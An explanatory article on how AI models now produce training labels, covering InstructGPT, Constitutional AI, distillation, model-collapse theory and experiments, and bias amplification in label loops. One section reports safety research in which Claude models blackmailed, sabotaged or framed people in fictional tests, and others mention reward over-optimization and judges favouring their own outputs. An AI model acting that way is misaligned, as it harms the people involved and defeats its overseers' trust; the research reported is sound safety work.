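# Using AI models to label training data, and what happens when model outputs become training targets

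## How models come to write the labels that other models learn from

Machine learning systems often learn from examples that each carry a label, the target that training pushes the system to reproduce. For a spam filter, the label is "spam" or "not spam". For a chatbot, it can be a whole reply to a question, a score for a reply, or a record of which of two replies is better. For most of the field's history, people produced these labels, often as annotators paid through crowd-work sites or hired as contractors by a developer. Language models now produce a large share of them, often because the developer has arranged it, but sometimes because a hired annotator has secretly pasted the task into a chatbot and submitted its answer.

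### Where labels enter training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Nobody needs to label that text, because it already contains the next token. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers then use labels to improve it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a method that later work still builds on. They worked with about 40 contractors to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

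Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model trained to reproduce those answers token by token. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts, with the written answers as labels.

Next come preference labels, which record which of two or more answers an annotator judged better. For each of some 33,000 prompts an annotator ranked between four and nine answers from the model, so a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise choices. To these choices the team fitted a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out one number, the reward. No annotator ever writes that number down. Training has to find rewards that make the annotators' choices likely, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

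$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

The formula turns the gap between two rewards into the chance that an annotator picks A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead for A of 1, 2 or 3 gives 73%, 88% or 95%. Training minimises −log P for whichever answer the annotator chose. The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scored that answer 2 higher than the other, but 2.13, with a much larger correction, if it scored it 2 lower.

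The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift the scale until the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The formula also gives each answer a single reward, regardless of who is judging. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, it gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's, whether all 100 were unsure or two groups firmly disagreed. Disagreement among annotators is not rare, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

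The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its fine-tuned version, because optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model produces answers that score well but aren't good. The signal at this stage already comes from a model rather than a person, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues pointed out in *Constitutional AI* (2022). InstructGPT's reward model was still trained on human choices, but when a model makes those choices too, the reward model learns that model's judgments instead.

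### Feedback, imitation and substitution

In AI feedback, a language model called a judge scores or ranks answers in place of a person. The developer can fit a reward model to the judge's preference labels, as above, or have the judge supply rewards directly while the other model trains. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, groups both methods under the same heading. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) call a judge that writes its verdict as text a generative reward model, to distinguish it from older reward models that output only a number.

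Much of the appeal of AI labels is their low price. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and an AI label costs less than a cent.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger model. In the simplest version, the developer runs supervised fine-tuning on answers written by the teacher instead of by contractors. A more detailed version uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token as the label. After "The capital of Australia is", a written answer supplies one next word, while the teacher's probabilities might be 0.93 for "Canberra" and 0.05 for "Sydney", and the student learns to match all of the probabilities.

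Both versions have the weakness that the student trains on the teacher's texts but in use must continue its own, including texts with an early mistake that the teacher would never have made. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher grade each token. Lambert gives the grade as the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's, so it is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student did. Distillation differs from AI feedback partly in degree, but the difference matters because a judge only has to recognise a good answer, whereas a teacher whose texts serve as labels has to write one.

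Undisclosed substitution happens without the developer deciding to use a model. An annotator submits a model's output as their own judgement, and it enters the dataset as a human label. The label may be identical to one a judge model would have produced, but the developer hasn't chosen the model, written its instructions or compared its choices with people's. If several annotators consult the same chatbot, their agreement looks like independent confirmation even though their labels come from the same source.

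### Constitutional AI, step by step

The term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" comes from a December 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human preference labels, and wrote 16 principles about harm, which they called a constitution.

The first phase produced written answers. The researchers gave the model a prompt that invited a harmful answer. In their example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then appended an instruction to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and the model wrote a critique saying that this invaded the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. Next they asked the model to rewrite its answer, and the new version advised against the break-in. They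 ran this cycle four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. For large models, harmlessness scores were about the same when the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision.

In the second phase, which produced preference labels, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate model then received the conversation, one of 16 principles (for instance, to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say) and the two answers as options A and B. The researchers took the probabilities it gave to the two options, scaled them to sum to one, and used those as the label instead of a single choice.

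Under Bradley-Terry, a label of 0.8 for response A pulls the reward gap towards log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Such soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the team had the judge reason in writing first, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so the team limited every label to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. This caps the target gap at about 0.41. Without the limit, the trained models drifted towards extreme responses.

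The rest of the procedure follows InstructGPT. The team trained a reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning against it. People still wrote the principles and the worked examples in the judge's prompt, and they supplied every helpfulness label.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models that had learned from human harmlessness labels. This doesn't quite show that AI labels are better than human ones, because, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the instructions had changed. The annotators who produced the human labels had picked the more harmless answer, which favoured canned refusals, while the crowdworkers in the final test had instructions to prefer answers that explained their objection. Part of the measured gap therefore reflects a change in what the developer wanted. A developer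 can express such a change at once by rewriting a principle, but existing labels still reflect the old preference. With too much training, the models also became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers.

### What developers report now

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution, a list of standalone principles, with one that explains its reasoning. Anthropic says Claude uses the new document to write training conversations, write responses that follow it, and rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions of Claude. The model still judges responses, as it did in 2022, but now also writes much of the material around those judgments.

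*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline at Anthropic in detail. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing, sabotaging or framing people in fictional tests where doing so would serve its assigned goal. They first generated scenarios much like the tests and used a judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%.

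A different dataset did far better, even though its scenarios give the ethical dilemma to the user and the model only gives advice. The team split the constitution into sections and generated scenarios from them. For each scenario, Claude drafted a user's prompt, improved it, and answered it under an instruction to respond in the constitution's spirit. Claude then reviewed the exchange against the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit. With all these steps, the rate fell to about 1%. When the team skipped improving the prompts, it was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it was 19%, close to the rate at the start of the experiments.

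Claude Sonnet 4 was both the labeller in that pipeline and the student in the main comparisons. The team chose it as the labeller over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 misbehaved more often in the same tests. The student therefore improved by training on labels from a copy of itself, which had the advantage of a page of text to read and a chance to review the draft.

Anthropic's formal disclosures give less detail. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the model was trained partly on synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic models that are not on the market, and that reinforcement learning used preference data, but it gives no proportions. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* still lists human annotation among the company's data sources, alongside generation by models.

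According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its current model series, the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models, which need extensive human annotation, for tasks where no simple rule or test can check the answer. Instead, the model being trained grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answering. DeepSeek reports better performance from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The report also describes on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers into one student, so the final model learns from AI feedback and from imitation at different stages.

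Models have replaced human annotators unevenly. Lambert judges that they have largely taken over writing answers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference labels, academic studies find AI labels about as good as human ones, but the leading companies still pay for human preference data and guard it as a competitive advantage. This suggests that the cheaper AI labels are not a full substitute, though the evidence is indirect and companies can be wrong about what they need.

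### Inputs, labels and rounds

"Synthetic data" covers both generated inputs and generated labels, which can have different effects. An input is what the model receives during training, and a label is the target it learns to produce. The same text can be either. A reply is a label when a student model trains to reproduce it, and an input when a judge model compares it with another reply.

| Training set | Who wrote the prompts | Who supplied the label |
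|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, written answers | Users and contractors | Contractors |
| InstructGPT, preferences | Users and contractors | Contractors |
| Constitutional AI, helpfulness preferences | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness preferences | Crowdworkers (42,496) and a model (140,335) | A model, with 16 principles |
| Claude's ethical-advice set, 2026 | Claude | Claude, with the constitution in view |

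Kutasov and colleagues tested the effects of polishing generated prompts and generated answers separately, and found that nearly all of the difference came from polishing the answers. They tested only one dataset and one behaviour, but their finding is a reason to check, for any result on synthetic data, whether the researchers generated the prompts or the answers.

The number of times the process repeats also matters. Constitutional AI revises each answer several times, but the judge's labels train the next model only once. In a label loop, one model's outputs become labels for the next, whose outputs may label the one after. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) include this repetition in their definition of self-improvement, in which each round "depends on and amplifies prior results". They are referring to gains, and see the approach as a way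 around the cost of expert labels and the limits of human judgement, but errors can also pass from one round to the next.

Ouyang and colleagues also described repeated rounds, but they collected new human comparisons of the latest model's answers each time. Anthropic's use of Claude to train later Claudes seems to fall in between, as a loop across model generations to which people keep adding new documents and annotations.

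### When a model's label can add something

Suppose a developer samples answers from a model and trains the same model on them, with no selection and no editing. On average nothing happens. For answers y drawn from the model's own distribution p for a prompt x,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0,$$

which means that the pushes towards different answers cancel out exactly. What remains is the sampling error of a finite dataset, and over many rounds such error can contribute to model collapse, the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output.

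So the label has to draw on something besides the student's own answer. In distillation, that is a better model. In Anthropic's pipeline, it was the text of the constitution and another pass over the draft. It can also be outside evidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes medical training in which a model assigns rewards based on patient records, conversations and rubric standards.

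A model used as a judge also adds its own bias to the labels. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce a bias that every label shares. Some judges demonstrably prefer their own answers to those of other models. If such a judge graded its own successor, its labels would be very consistent but could still be biased.

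The question for the evidence, then, is when a model's label adds information that the student lacks and when it only repeats what the student has already learned.

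## Theory and tests of training on generated data

Sampling error causes a model to change when it trains on its own unselected outputs. Any finite set of outputs contains slightly too much of some things and too little of others. This has little effect in one round, but the next model learns from the skewed set, and sampling from that model adds more error. The process is easiest to follow when models generate whole examples, such as complete texts, rather than labels for inputs that came from people.

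### A Gaussian fitted to its own samples

Take a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, whose variance σ² measures its spread. Draw n numbers from it, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw n numbers from the fit, and repeat, throwing away the old numbers each time. The standard fit, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. Its mean is the sample average, and its variance is the average squared distance from that sample average. The numbers lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small:

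$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1} \mid \sigma^2_t] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_t] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma^2_0$$

With n = 100, each round reduces the expected variance by 1%, leaving about 37% after 100 rounds. With n = 1,000, the same reduction takes 1,000 rounds.

The obvious repair is to divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the bias, so that the expected variance never changes. It doesn't help. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and such factors don't cancel: a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99%. With n = 100, the median run is down to about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs in which the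 variance has grown hold the average at 100%. (For the maximum-likelihood fit, the median is about 13%.)

Averages can therefore be misleading about a typical run. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) analyze a case where the mean is known and only the variance is estimated. After T rounds, the expected squared error of the estimate is ((1 + 2/n)^T − 1)σ⁴, which grows without limit. Yet the probability that the variance has fallen below any given threshold, however small, goes to 1. Almost every run ends up producing nearly identical numbers, and a few runs with very large variance account for the growth in the average error.

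Something similar happens with language, which is more like a long list of items than a bell curve. Suppose a word makes up one in every M words and the next training set has M words. The word has about a 37% chance of being missing from that set. If it is missing, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If the process runs long enough, only one item remains, and each item's chance of being that one equals its original share.

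All of this comes from what Shumailov and colleagues call statistical approximation error, which would vanish with infinitely many samples. They name two other sources of error. Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the true distribution, as when a single Gaussian is fitted to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for instance the choice of training objective, and would persist even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. The three errors can compound or partly offset one another, and a more flexible model may fit either the true distribution or the noise more closely. They also distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance.

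### The 2024 language-model experiment

The article's best-known evidence comes from OPT-125m, a Meta language model that was very small for its time, with 125 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured its perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

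They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which together made a dataset as large as the original. They ran each experiment five times. When later generations got no real text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". That range seems inconsistent with the 34 given for the first model, but on any reading the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than the model before fine-tuning, which scored 115. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance worsened only slightly.

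In the example that made the paper famous, the models continued a passage about medieval church towers. The first model wrote muddled but relevant sentences about architecture, and the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Because small language models often repeat themselves, the researchers also tried penalising repetition, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

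The prompts in every round were real Wikipedia passages, so the models generated only the continuations. The team produced these with beam search, a method that tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. Beam search removes unusual text before any sampling error occurs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism of the Gaussian example.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

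In the Gaussian example, and in the harsher version of the OPT experiment, each generation's data replaces the last. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when generated data is added to the original data instead. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on the original stories plus all those generated so far.

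The table gives losses on held-out original stories for the smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters. Lower losses are better. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0.3 a model mostly picks its most probable tokens.

| Training data | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new stories | 1.82 | 1.74 | – |
| New stories only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
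| New stories only, in growing amounts | 1.82 | 2.18 | – |
| Old and new stories, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – |
| New stories only, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

The third row controls for dataset size. The generated dataset grew to match the accumulated one, and the model still got worse, so the benefit in the first row isn't merely a matter of having more text. Low-temperature sampling severely degraded the model when the old data were gone but did almost no harm when they were still there. Beam search also favors likely text, so it probably caused part of the decline in OPT-125m, but we can't tell how much from a different model and dataset.

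The small improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 may have come from extra training steps rather than from the content of the generated stories, since the later models had more text per pass. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories data, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping a fixed source, not specifically a human-written one.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model of molecular shapes, and they proved a limit on the error for linear regression, where a model regenerates only the labels. Their results for images were less clear. Models trained on photographs of celebrities' faces came to produce a single kind of face when each round's data replaced the last. When the data accumulated, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces kept the main variation, such as gender, but details like glasses seemed to disappear. The models could still represent glasses,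 since they could reconstruct them in a photograph they were shown, but they had stopped producing them unprompted.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Whether those faces had collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues found that an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training on accumulating data and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's team looked at the same graph and said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

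Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. The table pairs each definition with a case from the experiments above.

| What "collapse" means | A case that fits |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Low-temperature stories without the old data |
| Average error rises at all | OPT-125m, even with 10% real text |
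| Average error grows without limit | The Gaussian with a fixed n |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | The Gaussian again |
| More data helps less than it should | None of these experiments measured it |
| Whole clusters of the data vanish or merge | Faces without the old data |
| Rare cases vanish | Glasses, even with the old data |
| Output appears that real data would never contain | Blue-tailed jackrabbits |

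A single paper can shift between these definitions. In the Gaussian theorem, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the fitted mean takes a random step each round, not because the tails vanish. They also note that in an earlier version of the OPT experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. This isn't collapse by most of the eight definitions, and it qualifies mainly because later models wrote text that the original model would never have produced.

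The position paper mainly criticizes the realism of the studies. It lists five conditions that Schaeffer's team believes describe how leading developers pretrain models: computing power grows, datasets grow, data quality improves, generated data accumulate alongside real data, and the share of real data falls. Experiments that delete all earlier data violate the fourth condition, since existing internet data remain available after a model is trained. Giving more weight to studies that better match these conditions, the team forecasts that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. They expect models to lose rare cases, but consider it unclear how many and how fast.

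The argument that older data remains on the internet is persuasive for pretraining. It applies less easily to the labelled datasets used afterwards, which are smaller and which developers assemble on purpose. A team can choose to discard last year's human-written answers and quickly regenerate them with a newer model.

If a model copies the frequencies of items in its data, the expected number of rounds until total collapse, when only one item is left, is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the stock of public text at about a quadrillion tokens and conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Their arithmetic is right, but total collapse is the slowest of the possible harms. A word that appears about once in the dataset can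 disappear in the first round, however large the dataset is.

### When collapse can be avoided

Theorists have since tried to pin down how much has to be kept. If each generation's data replaces the last, the remaining option is to generate more each time. Xu and colleagues show why with the mean of a Gaussian whose variance is 1. Each round adds the reciprocal of its sample size to the expected squared error:

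$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\mu_T - \mu)^2\right] = \frac{1}{n} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{n_t}$$

With a constant sample size n, the total after T rounds is T/n, which grows without limit. If the sample doubles every round, the total never exceeds 2/n. Growth in proportion to the round number is slightly too slow to keep the total bounded, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The sample has to grow faster than that, and faster still if the fitting method is noticeably biased. In the size-matched control with TinyStories, samples grew in proportion to the round number, and the model did deteriorate, though more slowly than with samples of constant size.

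For accumulating data, Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove a much more general result than earlier ones for particular families of models. They start with n real examples and add n generated ones per round, so after 100 rounds only about 1% of the data is real. Under smoothness conditions of a kind that statisticians have long assumed for maximum likelihood, the error stays, with high probability, within a bound that shrinks like 1/√n and doesn't grow with the number of rounds, even as the share of real data approaches zero. For this to hold, n only has to grow as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

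Without these conditions, accumulating data doesn't always prevent collapse. The same paper constructs families of distributions for which maximum likelihood succeeds on real data and then fails almost at once. In one of them, the first model is an excellent approximation and the second, with a probability that doesn't shrink, is a bad one, even though all the original data are still in the training set. These families were constructed as counterexamples, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

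Developers also train models on one another's outputs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. Sources that never change, such as human data or a frozen model, count as stable. In this analysis, a model that learns only from itself collapses, meaning that its error becomes much larger than if it had trained on the same amount of natural data. A model that learns from a collapsing model also collapses, even if it has a stable source as well. If every model upstream of a given model has a path back to a stable source, that model's error stays under control for any number of training rounds. This helps explain why distillation works even when all the labels are generated, since the teacher model does not change.

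Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested groups of models using OPT-125m and GPT-2. They split a fixed quantity of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model, pooled and shuffled the copies' output, divided it among them again, and repeated this for ten rounds. The single model did best at first because it had all the data, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Averaged over the ten rounds, four models did best. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Mixing in 10% real text also helped, though less than splitting the data did. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, the less diverse groups deteriorated more. Ten rounds are too few to show whether splitting prevents the decline or only postpones it, and Wu's analysis gives some reason to suspect it only postpones the decline when nothing in the network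 stays fixed.

### An experiment on group bias

A model can get worse for some of the people it describes even when its average error looks good. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested for this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote its own biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by imitating three examples. The researchers trained the same model on these biographies and repeated the process for five rounds without keeping earlier data.

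The test gave the model real biographies it hadn't seen and had it choose between each person's actual profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The researchers then compared how often it chose correctly for men and for women. Their summary measure of the gap was 13.2 after training on human text. One round of training on biographies continued by a model raised it to 15.8, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 42.1% to 42.0%. After five rounds the gap was 19.4.

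These results support the paper's claim that bias grows before ordinary measures show a problem, but the rest are less clear. By the fifth round the MMLU score had dropped to 32.1%, a clear sign of trouble. With biographies imitated from examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5, about where it began. By then the MMLU score was 24.6%, no better than guessing among four options, and accuracy on the professions had fallen from 80% to 72%, so the gap may have narrowed because the model had become worse for everyone.

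Perplexity was the only measure that improved throughout, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continued version, but it was also the least informative. Proskurina's team computed it on whatever text the model was training on at the time. The drop would have looked like steady progress to a developer who monitored only perplexity, but it mostly shows that the model's own biographies were becoming easier to predict, as one would expect if they were losing variety.

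Counting the members of a group can also mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on pictures of clothing, mixing new real images with images from earlier models, some of them deliberately perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbations had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had scattered the actual bags away from the centre of their group.

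### Whether deployed models show collapse

Lambert argues in his textbook that developers have largely avoided model collapse, which he associates with models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output. He says developers can mostly prevent it by mixing in human data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. In his view, the leading models need generated data to reach their best performance. The success of these pipelines is good evidence that training on generated data doesn't inevitably ruin a model, but much weaker evidence that models preserve rare cases. A model can improve on every benchmark while its outputs become less varied, because benchmarks mostly reward one good answer rather than a variety of them. A quality filter may speed up this loss of variety if it rejects good examples because they are unusual.

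In 2026, a lighthouse keeper named Elias Thorne became an example of narrowing because he kept appearing in stories by different chatbots. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave five prompts to four current models and collected 20,000 stories. Eleven words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and the professions of clockmaker and librarian, turned up in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between the models. According to Gizmodo, the news site 404 Media reported that the name Elias Thorne was spreading, and IFLScience says it now appears as the author of AI-generated books, including an alternative guide to treating cancer.

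The paper's evidence suggests that the models learned the eleven words from preference data rather than from a web full of generated stories. The words are uncommon in both published literature and pretraining data, but Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data that all current models have probably used. Gizmodo reports that they mention WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, as a possible example. IFLScience presents the phenomenon as AI contaminating itself with its own output, which is partly right but less specific.

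Even there, lighthouse stories are rare. Many of the stories in such data involve copyrighted characters or adult content, and the authors' theory is that training steers models away from both, which leaves the harmless lighthouse keeper unusually prominent. The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes this plausible. When training maximises a reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model p₀, the ideal result is

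$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose lighthouse stories make up 1% of what the model writes, and annotators prefer them to other stories 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.5. With β = 0.1, the lead multiplies the weight of lighthouse stories by e⁵, or about 148, and their share grows to 60%. These numbers are illustrative, and real training stops short of the ideal. Still, a mild preference can make a rare kind of output common in a single round, even if people supply every label.

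This kind of narrowing is usually called mode collapse, and it can happen without repeated training on model outputs. The Elias stories are strong evidence that deployed models write much less varied fiction than people do. They are also reasonable evidence that small datasets used late in training can shape the output of several companies' models at once and, if WildChat is the cause, that one model's habits reached its successors. They don't show a decline from generation to generation, because they cover four models at a single point in time. To find such a decline, researchers would have to give the same prompts to successive releases of a model and see whether the share of stories with lighthouses rises. To find the cause, they would have to train one model twice, with and without the suspected preference data.

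## Theory of loops in which only the labels are generated

In many labelling loops, the photographs or questions still come from the real world, and a model supplies only the tags or answers. Rare inputs therefore can't vanish from the training data, as they can when a model writes whole stories or biographies. However, the relation between inputs and their labels can still drift.

### A ceiling on bias

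In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine an image-tagging model on the internet. Some users tag their photographs by hand, others accept the model's tags, and the developer later collects photographs from both groups to train the next version. Each round adds m examples labeled by humans and k examples labeled by the latest model. The dataset keeps everything from earlier rounds, and the photographs always come from the same distribution.

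To track bias, pick a quantity such as the share of photographs tagged "nurse". The calibration error δ is a limit on how far, on average, this share in a model's own labels can differ from the share in the labels it trained on. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows, then in every round the average gap between the model's share and the original human share satisfies

$$\text{bias amplification} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

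With m = 1,000, k = 4,000 and δ = 0.02, the ceiling is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. A tag that people give to half of all photographs would stay on between 40% and 60% of them, however long the loop runs.

The error has a ceiling because human labels correct the dataset more the further it has drifted. Suppose the training labels are off by b. The new model labels are off by up to b + δ, so they raise the dataset's error by an amount proportional to at most kδ, while the new human labels lower it in proportion to mb. The two effects balance at b = kδ/m, which is 0.08 here. The next model adds up to 0.02, so its labels are off by at most 0.10.

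The guarantee disappears as m shrinks. With 100 human labels among 5,000 new ones, the ceiling is 1.00, which rules out nothing. With no human labels, the formula gives no finite limit. The proof also contains a bound for each round, which is more informative here. The table applies this per-round bound to a dataset that starts with 20,000 human labels and gains 5,000 labels a round, with δ = 0.02.

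| Rounds | 1,000 new human labels a round | No new human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
| No end | 0.10 | No limit |

Even without new human labels, the bound rises only slowly, because the first 20,000 human labels remain in the dataset. If the developer also discarded the old data each round, the bound would grow by 0.02 with every model and reach 0.10 by the fifth. With 1,000 new human labels a round, the bound would never exceed 0.10, even if the developer discarded all the old data.

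### Best guesses and sampled labels

The outcome then depends on the size of δ, which can be large even for a very accurate model. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with photographs of women in health care that give no clue whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. Suppose people have labelled 200 of 300 such photographs "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely label will label the next 300 "nurse" too, which raises the share of "nurse" labels from 67% to 83%. Another 300 raise it to 89%. A model that samples labels in the proportions it has seen will label about 200 of the next 300 "nurse", so the share stays at about 67%.

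The most likely label is right for 67% of these women, but a sampled label is right for only 56%. A developer who judged the two methods only by the accuracy of individual labels would therefore choose the most likely label, even though this method distorts the dataset.

Earlier research had found that many image classifiers don't drift badly, even though they normally output their best guess. When a classifier has trained until it fits nearly every training label, its guesses within a group of hard-to-distinguish images tend to vary in about the same proportions as the training labels. Taori and Hashimoto show that their ceiling applies to such classifiers if this pattern holds for the groups in question, but the pattern is a conjecture.

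They then ran the loop in three settings. The mildest used small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs, with 50,000 at the start and 5,000 more added in each of 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, because the dataset was ten times as large by the end. Another classifier supplied the stand-ins for human labels. When the researchers cut the training set back to 50,000 pictures in every round, the dog share drifted further.

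A model that labels who is doing what in a photograph did much worse. For activities such as cooking, where 60% to 80% of the human labels identified the person as a woman (about 70% on average), the first model, trained on human labels alone, predicted a woman 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Ordinary training had therefore caused most of the distortion, and the loop added the last 5 to 7 points. For activities with a moderate majority of men, the predicted share of women fell below 10%. The ceiling is useless when the calibration error is 20 points, because it permits a gap of 40 points even if people supply half the new labels.

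For text, a small GPT-2 model wrote the second halves of real sentences, and these completions, which serve as the labels, made up 80% of the new data. The researchers counted quotation marks because the model's repetitive passages often contained many of them. Over 13 rounds of near-ordinary sampling, the average count per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the predicted ceiling. The prediction used the first model's error as an estimate of δ, which can be too low. Also, a language model's most probable completions don't necessarily reproduce the proportions in its training text.

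Beam search lowered toxicity instead. A classifier rated 23% of the training text as toxic but only 14.5% of the first model's completions, and after 13 rounds of beam search the share fell to 11.5%. A loop can therefore amplify a model's errors in a direction that a developer would welcome.

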